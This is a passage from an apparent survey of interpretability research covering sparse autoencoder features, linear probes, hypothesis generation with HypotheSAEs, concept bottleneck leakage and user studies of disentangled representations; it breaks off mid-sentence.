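SAE features might still be good inputs for a linear predictor even if they aren't the true factors. The usual alternative is a linear probe, a linear predictor fitted directly to the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B and SAEs that other researchers had trained on it. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a sparse logistic regression to them. They scored each predictor by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

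The SAE predictor beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected it to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, because a predictor using a few meaningful features should be less likely to overfit, but on average it didn't help in any of these cases. When they added it to the ordinary methods and used validation data to choose a method for each task, they chose the SAE predictor for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

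They also tried to reproduce an earlier positive result, which used the highest value of each feature across the whole text instead of its value at the last word. This raised the SAE's win rate to 19.6% on 60 of the datasets. When they gave the ordinary probes a comparable way to use the whole text, the rate fell to 8.7%. These figures apply to SAEs published by the end of 2024. Newer designs did slightly better in the study, but the trend was not statistically significant.

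A predictor with readable inputs could be worth having even if it is a little less accurate, because the inputs can help people see what it relies on. In one dataset, a single feature distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation, which led the researchers to discover that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But they made the same discovery with an ordinary probe by running it on other text and looking at where its output was highest.

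### Whether one feature holds one concept

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs separate concepts that are known in advance. They generated 382,459 training sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how strongly two of the labels were correlated. Linear probes trained on the labels matched the concepts better than any SAE, unless the correlation was above about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods when the concepts are already known. Sparse shift autoencoders were among the best of the unsupervised methods, and their scores held up even when two concepts were perfectly correlated.

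Most SAE features responded to only one concept, so they scored well on DCI disentanglement. They scored poorly on DCI completeness, which is high when a single feature captures a whole concept. Predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. A linear predictor on these features could therefore have ten weights for sentiment, and someone who looked only at the largest weight would underestimate how much sentiment matters.

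Mueller and colleagues then raised the feature most closely correlated with each concept and measured how the model's later activations changed. The intended concept became stronger, but others often changed too. For one standard type of SAE on the smaller of two language models, the intended effect averaged 0.29 times the combined size of the effects on the other concepts. For a top-k SAE the ratio was 0.84. In Menon and colleagues' small models, by contrast, changing a feature that closely tracked adjectives had no visible effect on the text.

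These results matter most for explaining the language model's own output. If a new predictor is fitted to SAE features, its weights describe exactly how the predictor uses those features, even if the language model uses them differently.

### What a successful probe proves

The accuracy of an ordinary probe doesn't show that a network organises its representation around the concept the probe detects. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can predict almost any smooth quantity from random features if there are enough of them. They propose also predicting in reverse, from the factors to the activations. This should also be accurate if the factors account for most of the variation in the activations.

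Researchers tested DINOv3, a large image network, on drawn scenes in which they knew the positions of four people and two animals. A linear probe explained 88% of the variation in the positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the activations. In an untrained copy of the network, the positions explained 2% of the variation in the activations. The 18% figure is low partly because 12 position values can't account for everything in a representation with 768 dimensions. In one of the two drawing styles, no set of 12 numbers could have linearly explained more than 61% of the variation in the activations, and the positions explained 21%, about a third of that maximum.

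Training had therefore increased the share of the representation's variation that was related to the positions, though most of it was still unrelated. This may matter when the data change. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on one drawing style and tested it on the other, the average correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

A rare feature, such as a wormhole, can have a low reverse score even if the network represents it perfectly, because it accounts for little of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that SAEs are better at detecting such features. Probes can also fail when a feature is present. With the two neurons above, no linear probe can respond to wormholes without also responding to stickers or leaves.

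### From texts to named hypotheses

Someone has to choose a concept before using a probe or testing for known concepts. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains most of the disappointing results, and that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Its main example is the team's own method, HypotheSAEs, which looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline.

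Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe the method in full:

1. An existing language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. A top-k SAE trained on the embeddings turns each list into roughly a thousand features, of which only a few are active.
3. A Lasso regression predicts the outcome from the features. The program adjusts the penalty until exactly the desired number of features, for example 20, have non-zero weights.
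4. For each of these features, the language model GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and writes a short phrase for what distinguishes them. It does this three times.
5. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether each phrase applies to 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts. The program keeps the phrase that separates the two groups best.

The naming steps are necessary because, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes, an SAE measures concepts but does not describe them in words.

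Movva and colleagues then tested the names without the SAE. GPT-4o-mini read new texts and marked which of the 20 phrases applied to each, and a regression predicted the outcome from these marks alone. They did this for headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. After a correction for testing many phrases at once, 45 of the 60 phrases had a significant weight, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods.

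| Data | Outcome | Significant phrases (of 20) | HypotheSAEs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | Which of two versions got more clicks | 15 | AUC 0.69 | AUC 0.66 |
| Reviews | Star rating | 15 | R² 0.76 | R² 0.78 |
| Speeches | Speaker's party | 15 | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.68 |

On reviews, a method that asks a language model for hypotheses directly scored better than HypotheSAEs. But some of its hypotheses nearly restated the outcome, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs produced more specific hypotheses about food poisoning or rude staff.

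In headlines, mentioning surprise or shock was associated with more clicks, and asking the reader a question was associated with fewer. Movva and colleagues test whether each phrase's weight in the joint regression is significant. They also report a separation score, the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the property. This score guards against suppressors, which show no such difference. A phrase can also predict the outcome only because it stands in for a variable the researcher already knows about, so *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) includes such variables when selecting the features.

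Names can be more informative than the word counts that political scientists have long used. An earlier study found that Democrats in Congress said "oil companies" more often, but the count doesn't show whether they were praising or attacking the companies. The corresponding phrase from HypotheSAEs describes the speaker as criticising them. A larger run produced 33 significant phrases about the speeches, and 28 of them still added information after Movva and colleagues accounted for 300 word combinations that, like "oil companies", one party uses more often.

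This test is stricter than most checks of a learned dimension, because the prediction has to work from the name alone. But a language model applied the names, so the test doesn't show that people would apply them in the same way. Peng and colleagues report that human raters found the hypotheses more helpful than those of other methods, but this doesn't show that people can use them correctly.

### How much of a feature a name covers

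Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive value a feature can lose when a name replaces it. Let precision be the share of texts fitting the name that activate the feature, and recall the share of texts activating the feature that fit the name. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the separation scores of the feature and the name differ by at most

(1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts that lack the feature or don't fit the name).

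Suppose that a feature is active in 5% of headlines and has a separation score of 0.16. If its name picks out those headlines with precision and recall of 0.9, the name's score differs from the feature's by at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, so it is at least 0.05. If precision and recall are both 0.8, the difference can be as large as 0.21, which is more than the feature's score, so the name might not predict the outcome at all.

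The check that selects the names compares strong activations with weak ones rather than measuring precision and recall over all texts, so the winning phrase describes what the feature responds to most. However, the Lasso multiplies the feature's weight by every activation, including the weak ones. A headline that slightly activates the surprise feature still gets a small contribution from it, even if nothing in the text is surprising.

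Some names are too narrow. In a test on Wikipedia articles with known topics, one name mentioned New York State highways when the true topic was roads throughout the northeastern United States. Other names are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reader who trusted this description would misunderstand nearly every prediction that depended on the feature.

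High scores for automatic names aren't conclusive either. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which the names of features taken from random structure also scored well. A good score shows that a description predicts when the feature is active on similar texts, but the feature may behave differently on other texts. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

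## When a statistical factor is a concept that people have

A name can describe a dimension well only if people have a concept for what the dimension represents. Researchers who study disentanglement often assume that people do, because they assume that people understand the factors that generated the data.

### The case from perception

The assumption is most plausible for sights and sounds. Whitney argues that people are very good at working out what produced them, and tend to represent the causes separately. When somebody switches on a lamp, we see the same chair in a brighter light, although nearly every pixel in a photograph of the room would change. If brains and disentangling algorithms both separate the causes of images, single neurons should resemble single dimensions of the algorithms' representations.

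Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, looked for this resemblance in two macaques. They used recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective brain area, made while the animals viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of these faces and selected 51 with high UDR scores, which measure agreement between training runs. They then used Lasso regression to predict each neuron's firing rate from a model's dimensions. Their alignment score is higher when the weight for each neuron is more concentrated on a single dimension.

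The β-VAEs scored higher than every alternative (p < 0.01 for each), including ordinary autoencoders, ICA, face-recognition networks, and a largely hand-built model of faces. They matched the monkeys' neurons about as well as small groups of those neurons matched the full set. When the researchers replaced the neurons with random weighted sums of neurons, the scores fell sharply, so the match depended on the axes, not only on the information. Across all 400 models, alignment correlated with UDR at 0.96.

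The β-VAEs captured only part of what the neurons encode. A single β-VAE dimension explained more than half as much variation as all 50 dimensions of the hand-built model for only about 10% of the neurons. A neuron can also respond to a property that the animal, or a person, has no concept of.

Higgins and colleagues therefore also showed 300 participants how two faces changed along each of 11 dimensions, and asked them to choose from 16 labels, such as "age" and "eye size", or "none of the above". On average, 32.1% of participants agreed on a label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% for the least clear dimension to 70.5% for the clearest. Some of the disagreement was between related labels, such as eye size and eye distance, so the average understates how similar people's answers were. But participants only had to recognise a suitable label, because six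 pilot participants had already picked out the ones that seemed to fit. About two-thirds still chose something other than the most popular label, even though faces are very familiar to people.

### Factors without a familiar name

Whitney limits his argument to data that resemble human experience, and gives the stock market as an exception. The best and most independent axis for predicting share prices might combine public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the chance that the US central bank will raise interest rates, a mixture no one has a word for. A representation with three separate numbers would be easier to understand, but it would describe the market's real axes of variation less accurately.

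The example is hypothetical, and how much it matters for a linear predictor depends on the mixture. If the mixture were 0.5 × opinion + 0.3 × confidence + 0.2 × interest rates, a weight of 10 on it would give the same predictions as weights of 5, 3 and 2 on the three familiar numbers. A reader would have two more weights but would know what each one meant. But Whitney has a more complex mixture in mind, and a linear predictor can't reproduce a non-linear mixture from its parts.

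The factors behind even a photograph of an apple may be unfamiliar to most people. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that an apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people don't understand. Redness, which nearly everyone understands, is not one of these causes. Concepts also differ between people. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" to explain a diagnosis, while the patient would want other terms, and a colour-blind grower may not be able to see how red an apple is.

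### Alignment with a person's own concepts

Marconato and colleagues conclude that we should compare a representation with the concepts of the person who will use it. They call a representation aligned if each dimension follows one of that person's concepts:

zⱼ = μⱼ(h, nⱼ),

where h is the concept that zⱼ follows, nⱼ is random noise and μⱼ is a function that meets two conditions:

- **No mixing:** while h stays fixed, zⱼ doesn't change, whatever happens to the other concepts or to factors the person doesn't understand.
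- **One direction:** as h increases, zⱼ on average always rises or always falls.

The conditions come from an imagined game in which a person has a knob for each of their concepts and watches the dimensions while turning one knob at a time. If a dimension changes with only one knob, and in a predictable direction, the person can name it after that knob's concept.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement as Marconato and colleagues define it, with people's concepts in place of the true factors. The second is an extra requirement. Suppose a dimension measures how far an apple's redness is from 50%. It depends only on redness, but apples that are 30% red and 70% red both get a value of 20. A grower who knew the dimension as "redness" would take a positive weight to mean that redder apples cost more, but very green ones would cost more too. Lachapelle and colleagues use a stricter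 definition of disentanglement, which allows only reordering and rescaling and would already exclude this dimension.

The change of standard therefore matters more than the second condition. Under the new standard, the entangled ripeness dimension described at the start can be aligned for a grower, but the wax thickness dimension may not be.

A looser version lets a group of dimensions represent a group of related concepts, such as two numbers that give an object's position as a distance and an angle. The person must then anticipate how the whole group will change. Marconato and colleagues say that only user studies can establish which groupings people can follow, but they expect that people could not follow one that mixes nose shape with sky colour.

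Measuring alignment requires knowing what value a person would give each of their concepts on many inputs. Crowd workers can't supply a doctor's concepts, and labels from online sources may combine several people's views. If the concepts can vary separately, existing disentanglement measures can test the first condition, and a rank correlation can test the second. Marconato and colleagues know of no suitable measure for concepts that affect each other, such as the temperature and colour of hot metal.

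Alignment also doesn't guarantee understanding, because people can be inattentive, confused or overwhelmed by information. It also doesn't show whether they can combine the factors' values with a linear predictor's weights.

### Concept bottleneck models

Instead of hoping that training will find people's concepts, researchers can supply them as labels. A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, does this in two stages. The first network looks at a photograph of a bird and estimates the probability of each labelled concept, such as "has black wings". The second stage, often a linear layer, predicts the species from these probabilities. When both stages learn together, training minimises

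task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the task loss measures errors in the species, the concept loss measures errors in the concepts, and λ sets their relative importance. Researchers can also train the concepts first, or train the second stage on the true labels.

A user can correct the model. If a dark photograph leads the network to give "has black wings" a probability of 0.3, a birdwatcher who knows the wings are black can set it to 1, and the second stage updates its prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats such corrections as a test of whether the model uses its concepts, since correct information should improve its predictions.

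A dimension trained on labels for a concept can still carry information beyond that concept. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it can happen through the exact values of the predicted probabilities.

### How "wing colour" can carry information about beaks

Suppose that we want to tell two species of bird apart. Half of the birds in each species are black all over and half are brown all over, so neither wing colour nor tail colour says anything about the species. Species A has a hooked beak and species B a straight one, but nobody has labelled the beaks. The two concepts are "wing colour" and "tail colour", with 1 for black and 0 for brown. Joint training might produce these values:

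| Bird | "Wing colour" | "Tail colour" | 100 × wing − 100 × tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, hooked beak (A) | 0.99 | 0.95 | +4 |
| Black, straight beak (B) | 0.90 | 0.95 | −5 |
| Brown, hooked beak (A) | 0.10 | 0.05 | +5 |
| Brown, straight beak (B) | 0.01 | 0.05 | −4 |

1. The network sees the beak and raises "wing colour" slightly when it is hooked.
2. Every value still rounds to the correct label, so both concepts appear to be 100% accurate.
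3. The linear layer subtracts one dimension from the other. The colour almost cancels out, and the remaining difference shows the shape of the beak.
4. The last column is the log-odds of species A, so the model identifies every bird correctly with at least 98% confidence.

Training pushes the model toward this arrangement. With perfect concept values, the concept loss would be zero, but the model could predict the species no better than chance, and the average task loss would be 0.69. With the values in the table, the two concept losses add up to 0.11 and the task loss falls to 0.01. If λ is 1, the total loss falls from 0.69 to 0.12.

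Someone reading the weights would now wrongly conclude that black wings are strong evidence for species A and a black tail is strong evidence against it. For a black bird with a hooked beak, wing colour contributes +49 and tail colour contributes −45, although neither is related to the species. "Tail colour" is a suppressor variable, like those described earlier, because it only removes the colour from the other dimension.

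Corrections can also make predictions worse. If a birdwatcher sets "wing colour" to 1 for the black bird with a straight beak, its score changes from −5 to +5, and a correct prediction becomes a confident mistake. If she then sets "tail colour" to 1, the score is 0, which favours neither class.

Marconato and colleagues trained a network to label the shape and size of small sprites that always appeared in the centre of the image. When the sprites appeared near the corners instead, a predictor could use the "shape" and "size" dimensions to identify a sprite's corner more often than chance allows. They prove that, under their assumptions, an aligned representation can't leak, but high accuracy on the concept labels doesn't prevent leakage.

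### Measuring leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy, which is how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor with access to the true concepts. In the bird example, this is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes task leakage, where a dimension contains more information about the outcome than its true label does, from inter-concept leakage, where the extra information is about another concept.

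*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage by shuffling the concept information so that it no longer matches the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% for a data set with ten categories. One popular model, which gets its concepts from an image-and-text network instead of human labels, leaked strongly because its final layer used the exact values of the concepts to identify the category. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

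A low leakage score can be misleading, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared the task leakage of four designs. The ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052, two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108, and an energy-based design scored 0.002. The energy-based design barely leaked because it predicted the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts wouldn't explain its predictions either. The comparison used only one training run per design.

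### Can a model do without leakage?

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before making the prediction, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an improvised limit on information. In the example, this removes the leak completely, but accuracy falls to 50%. Other remedies are meant to lose less accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts can influence each other and the outcome. GlanceNets, an earlier model by Marconato and others, combine a VAE with concept labels and make no prediction when an image is too different from the training data. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal to add unlabelled dimensions, on the theory that information leaks because the bottleneck is too small.

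Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model without the concept "has scales" will be poor at recognising reptiles unless it gets the information some other way. In tests on photographs of birds, models that restricted leakage lost more accuracy when they had fewer concepts. He calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds well to corrections. To encourage this, he suggests also training the model to predict well when all of its concepts have their true values.

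This defence is stronger for accuracy than for reading the weights. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. But if the missing information has its own unlabelled dimensions and the final layer is linear, a reader can see how much those dimensions contribute. In the bird example, the same information appears under the name "wing colour", so a reader can't see its contribution separately.

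In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrections to such models are safe. They used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes-or-no concepts. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained models that also had unlabelled dimensions, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions. But few users would check all 50, and in 91.2% of the orders, predictions were at some point worse on average than with no corrections at all.

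Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any correction that increases the model's error. The penalty reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in the loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Most of the remaining harm was therefore very small. Harm was greater when the list of concepts left more of the task unexplained. A program made all the corrections using the true labels, so the results don't include the mistakes people would make.

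### Building human judgement into training

*Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) uses two assumptions about what human concepts have in common, instead of labels for particular concepts. The first is that a concept affects a consistent part of an image, as a fringe affects the top of a face, so each dimension has a mask that limits where it can change the picture. The second is that the change looks simple. During training, the program alters one dimension, and a second network learns to recover the dimensions from the images before and after the change. Errors on the altered dimension count most, which encourages changes that are easy to recognise.

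The second assumption can help choose the axes. In a representation of coloured rooms, one dimension controlled the wall colour and the other the floor colour. Zhu and colleagues rotated the axes and used a vision network to estimate how much the image appeared to change along them. The total estimated change was lowest when each axis controlled one colour, although statistical independence was the same at every angle. The assumptions don't always hold. The masks slightly lowered the disentanglement score on dSprites, where a shape can appear anywhere, and the vision network gave colour saturation very little importance in faces. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a network can't learn from unlabelled data whether people want colour as red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness. They evaluated their method with automatic scores and by inspecting examples, and report no study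 with users.

Another option is to measure people's performance and use it to select a model, as Lage, Ross and colleagues did in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018). They first trained many models that were accurate enough. In each of ten rounds, machine-learning researchers received a list of feature values and a diagram of a decision tree, and worked out the tree's prediction. The program used their response times to choose the next tree, favouring those people were likely to read quickly. Response times fell over the rounds by more than practice could explain.

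The kind of simplicity that helped depended on the data. The process selected a tree that used few features for census records, and one with few branching points and short paths for mushrooms. In simulations, the best model by one measure of simplicity could rank far lower by another. These results are a reason to be cautious about treating sparsity as a general measure of interpretability, although the study with people used trees with meaningful inputs, not linear predictors on learned dimensions. Results from a pilot with online crowd workers varied too much between people to be useful.

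Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, asked for judgements about the concepts themselves. Their method works on tables with hundreds of columns, such as the diagnoses and prescriptions in patients' records:

1. The user names each concept and gives one feature that belongs to it, such as a diagnosis of generalised anxiety for "anxiety".
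2. The program proposes another feature that would improve the predictions and that the user seems likely to accept, judging by earlier answers.
3. The user accepts or rejects it. A patient has the concept if their record contains at least one accepted feature.
4. A logistic regression predicts the outcome from the concepts, and the program refits it after every accepted feature.

Each concept is either present or absent and has a list of features that anyone can read, so it can't carry extra information in its exact value. In tests on restaurant reviews and psychiatric records, the concepts matched prepared definitions in 71% and 78% of cases, compared with 61% and 65% for the best competing interactive method. Predictions were 78% accurate for restaurants and 61% for patients, compared with 94% and 67% for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The users were simulated and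 accepted every feature on the prepared lists. Lage and Doshi-Velez say how accurately real people would answer is an open question.

*Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, an earlier version of the work, includes a session with one practising psychiatrist. The task was to predict which patients with depression would receive a certain type of antipsychotic drug. The psychiatrist found most of the decisions "almost instantaneous", but hesitated over features that were related to a concept without clearly belonging to it, such as type II diabetes for "overweight". The finished model was

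score = 0.704 × insomnia + 0.589 × anxiety − 0.231 × overweight + constant.

Its list for "overweight" included two codes for type II diabetes and a diabetes drug. A slim patient with several of these entries would therefore count as overweight. A reader could discover this from the list, but not from the factor's name and its weight in the predictor.

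## Experiments on whether people grasp what each dimension does

Unlike Lage and Doshi-Velez's concepts, a dimension that a neural network computes from a picture has no list of contents, so people have to work out its meaning from examples, which researchers mostly show as latent traversals, exemplars or live sliders.

### Ways to show a dimension

The row of images in a latent traversal shows what one dimension does, but only from one starting point. The starting point matters in Sinelines, a collection of artificial curves that Ross and colleagues made for their study. Each curve is a straight line plus a wave:

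xₜ = slope·t + intercept + amplitude·sin(frequency·t + phase).

If the starting curve has an amplitude near zero, a traversal of frequency is a row of almost identical lines, and a viewer would conclude that the dimension does nothing. If the amplitude is large, the same traversal would show the waves moving closer together.

One row of images can also hide entanglement. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) shows handwritten digits from a model in which one dimension seems to control rotation. When this dimension changes while the digit is set to 5, some of the images turn into a 0 or a 6. Someone who saw only a row in which the digit stayed the same would think the dimension controlled only rotation.

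Researchers also choose which rows to print and what range of values each row covers. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) prints the six most sensitive of ten dimensions and puts the detailed results in a supplement. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) sets the range at 1.5 times the lowest and highest values in a batch of 128 images, so the ends of a row can show changes that are rare or absent in real inputs. The same paper notes that two dimensions may encode one factor, which people can easily miss when they look at one row at a time.

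Exemplars are inputs that score high or low on a dimension. They don't require a decoder, so they work even for networks that can't generate images. But exemplars also differ in other ways, and the viewer has to find what they share. If the ten highest-scoring apples are all large and red, the dimension could track either size or color. Exemplars also usually show only the extremes, not the many values in between.

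With live sliders, a person sets all the dimensions and watches the image change. Someone exploring Sinelines could raise the amplitude and then discover what frequency does. But sliders need a fast decoder, and they allow combinations of values that never occur in the data. They also take time to use, and a person may move them without forming any idea of what the dimensions mean.

### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

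Ross and colleagues turned the sliders into a test called interactive reconstruction:

1. The program picks two representations at random, and the model generates a starting image and a target image from them.
2. The person sees both images, a slider for each dimension and a percentage that shows how well the images agree.
3. The person moves the sliders until the agreement reaches 90%, or 75% for handwritten digits.
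4. After 30 seconds of active effort, or 45 for digits, the person may skip the target.

The same model generates both images, so some setting of the sliders always matches the target exactly. The main score is the completion rate, the share of targets that people reach. People who know what the sliders do should go almost straight to the target, while others have to search for it.

Ross and colleagues compared three models with five dimensions each on dSprites and Sinelines: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose sliders were the five true factors. The models' DCI disentanglement scores, in that order, were 0.14, 0.40 and 1 on dSprites and 0.21, 0.40 and 1 on Sinelines.

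The third data set was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with no known list of true factors. The five models compared on it were an autoencoder, a VAE, a β-TCVAE, InfoGAN and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. InfoGAN learns to generate images from which some of its input values can be recovered. The semi-supervised β-TCVAE received the digit labels during training, so people could choose the digit with a button and adjust its style with sliders.

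For comparison, other participants did a simpler single-dimension task, which resembles common tests of simulatability. They saw one image alongside traversals or exemplars of a hidden dimension, and had to say whether that dimension was low, medium or high in the image. They answered two questions per dimension and learned the correct answer after each.

Ninety people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, worked with the artificial data sets. Fifteen people did each of the six combinations of data set and task (reconstruction, traversals or exemplars), and everyone worked with all three models. Another 105 people reconstructed digits, each with only one of seven models (15 people per model). Ten students also reconstructed digits while thinking aloud, after a pilot in which three other people worked with the artificial data.

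To get these samples, Ross and colleagues needed 115 crowd workers for the artificial data and 156 for the digits. In the digit study, they excluded anyone who reached none of the seven targets. Some hadn't noticed the buttons, and others seemed to have given up. This rule kept 88% of participants for the semi-supervised model with ten dimensions but only 42% for the autoencoder with ten, so it made the autoencoder, the hardest model, look better than it was. If we include the excluded people, the autoencoder's completion rate falls from 35% to about 15% and the semi-supervised model's from 71% to about 62%.

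### How many targets people reached

| Model (five dimensions) | dSprites | Sinelines | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| InfoGAN | – | – | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | – | – | 73% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% | – |

On both artificial data sets, people reached far more targets with the true factors than with the autoencoder. The differences remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. Results with the VAE fell between these two, so the order of the models matched their disentanglement scores.

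The DCI scores didn't fully predict how difficult people found a representation, though. The VAE scored 0.40 on both data sets, but people rated its difficulty at 6.2 out of 7 on dSprites and 4.1 on Sinelines. With the true factors, the ratings were 4.2 on dSprites and 4.0 on Sinelines. This may be because people find some mixtures of factors much easier to handle than others, even when the DCI scores are equal. On Sinelines, the VAE had separate dimensions for slope and intercept, and a pilot participant recognised both quickly. On dSprites, two sliders moved the shape diagonally, which another participant found confusing.

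Even with the true factors, people missed 25% of the targets on dSprites and 17% on Sinelines. The completion rate therefore partly depends on things other than understanding, such as patience and precision with a slider.

The results for digits are less certain. The difference between the semi-supervised model and the autoencoder had a p-value of 0.0006, which would normally count as strong evidence but missed the corrected threshold of 0.00011. The difference did meet that threshold on a related measure, how far the image stayed from the target over the whole attempt. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the β-TCVAE against the autoencoder. The ordinary VAE did no better than the autoencoder.

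The semi-supervised model had the best result on digits, but much of its success also came from labels, which built one human concept, the digit's identity, into the model. All ten students who thought aloud mentioned being able to choose the digit, and eight of them also found the model's sliders at least partly understandable.

### Ten dimensions, and the names people gave

Doubling the number of dimensions from five to ten barely changed the average completion rates, which fell from 38% to 35% for the autoencoder and from 73% to 71% for the semi-supervised model. The median number of targets completed, out of seven, fell from three to one for the autoencoder and rose from five to six for the semi-supervised model. But the students who thought aloud agreed less strongly that they understood many of the model's dimensions when it had ten (an average of 2.4 out of 5) than when it had five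 (3.6).

The students could type names next to the sliders. Five of them used the models with five dimensions, and on average only one of the five named any given dimension of the autoencoder. All five named at least one dimension of the β-TCVAE and at least one of the semi-supervised model. For one slider of the semi-supervised model, the five names were "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw", which describe similar changes. For another, the names described different changes and included "up", "Widthish" and "paint white".

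Names for the β-TCVAE's dimensions often listed digits, such as "3-5-6", because moving a slider turned one digit into another. Such a name is accurate but would be hard to use when reading a predictor's weights, since no everyday property runs from 3 through 5 to 6. Ross and colleagues themselves judged which names were consistent, based on at most five names per dimension.

### Why the simpler task failed

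The single-dimension task didn't clearly separate the models. Guessing would score 33%. With exemplars on dSprites, people scored 61% for the autoencoder, 76% for the VAE and 75% for the true factors. On Sinelines, they scored highest for the autoencoder, the most entangled model, at 81%, compared with 67% for the VAE and 65% for the true factors. None of these differences met the corrected significance threshold.

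Participants in the pilot said they compared the image with the examples and chose the group that looked most similar, without working out what the dimension meant. One called this "blind trust" in visual matching. Matching was sometimes trivial with the autoencoder, because the examples with high values on a dimension all looked alike, and so did those with low values.

The true factors sometimes made matching nearly impossible. A shape rotated by almost 360 degrees looks like one that has hardly rotated, so the "low" and "high" examples of rotation were almost identical. The phase of a wave has the same problem. Frequency is impossible to see when the curve is nearly flat. Scores on such factors fell to about chance, even though the concepts are simple.

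Rotation would also cause trouble in a linear predictor, because a nonzero weight on it can give two images that look the same contributions at opposite ends of the scale. So people's difficulty with this dimension was partly due to a real defect in the representation, even though the dimension matched a true factor perfectly.

The layout affected the answers too. In dSprites traversals, people did badly on horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images, but scored almost perfectly on vertical position.

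When people only had to match pictures, with exemplars on Sinelines, their average agreement that the dial made sense was 3.7 out of 5 for both the autoencoder and the true factors, so their impressions didn't reveal the problem. They rated the autoencoder as much harder in the reconstruction task, where they had to use the dials.

### Whether understanding explains the results

People might have reached more targets with some models only because those models generate less varied images, so even moving the sliders at random would bring someone close to the target sooner. Ross and colleagues considered this explanation and used reconstruction error as a rough guide to variety, since a model that can reconstruct many different inputs gives people a larger space to search.

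The dSprites results fit this explanation. The true-factor model had the highest reconstruction error and the autoencoder the lowest, so people did best with the model that had the smallest search space. The Sinelines results contradict it, because people did best with the true-factor model even though it reconstructed every curve perfectly. On digits, people also reached more targets with the semi-supervised model than with the β-TCVAE, although its lower error (20.8 against 25.4) suggests a larger search space. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the buttons for the digit gave people an extra, very powerful control.

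The reply deals with the size of the search space but not with its shape. Suppose that the visible mismatch between two pictures of apples is

9 × (error in size)² + (error in tilt)²,

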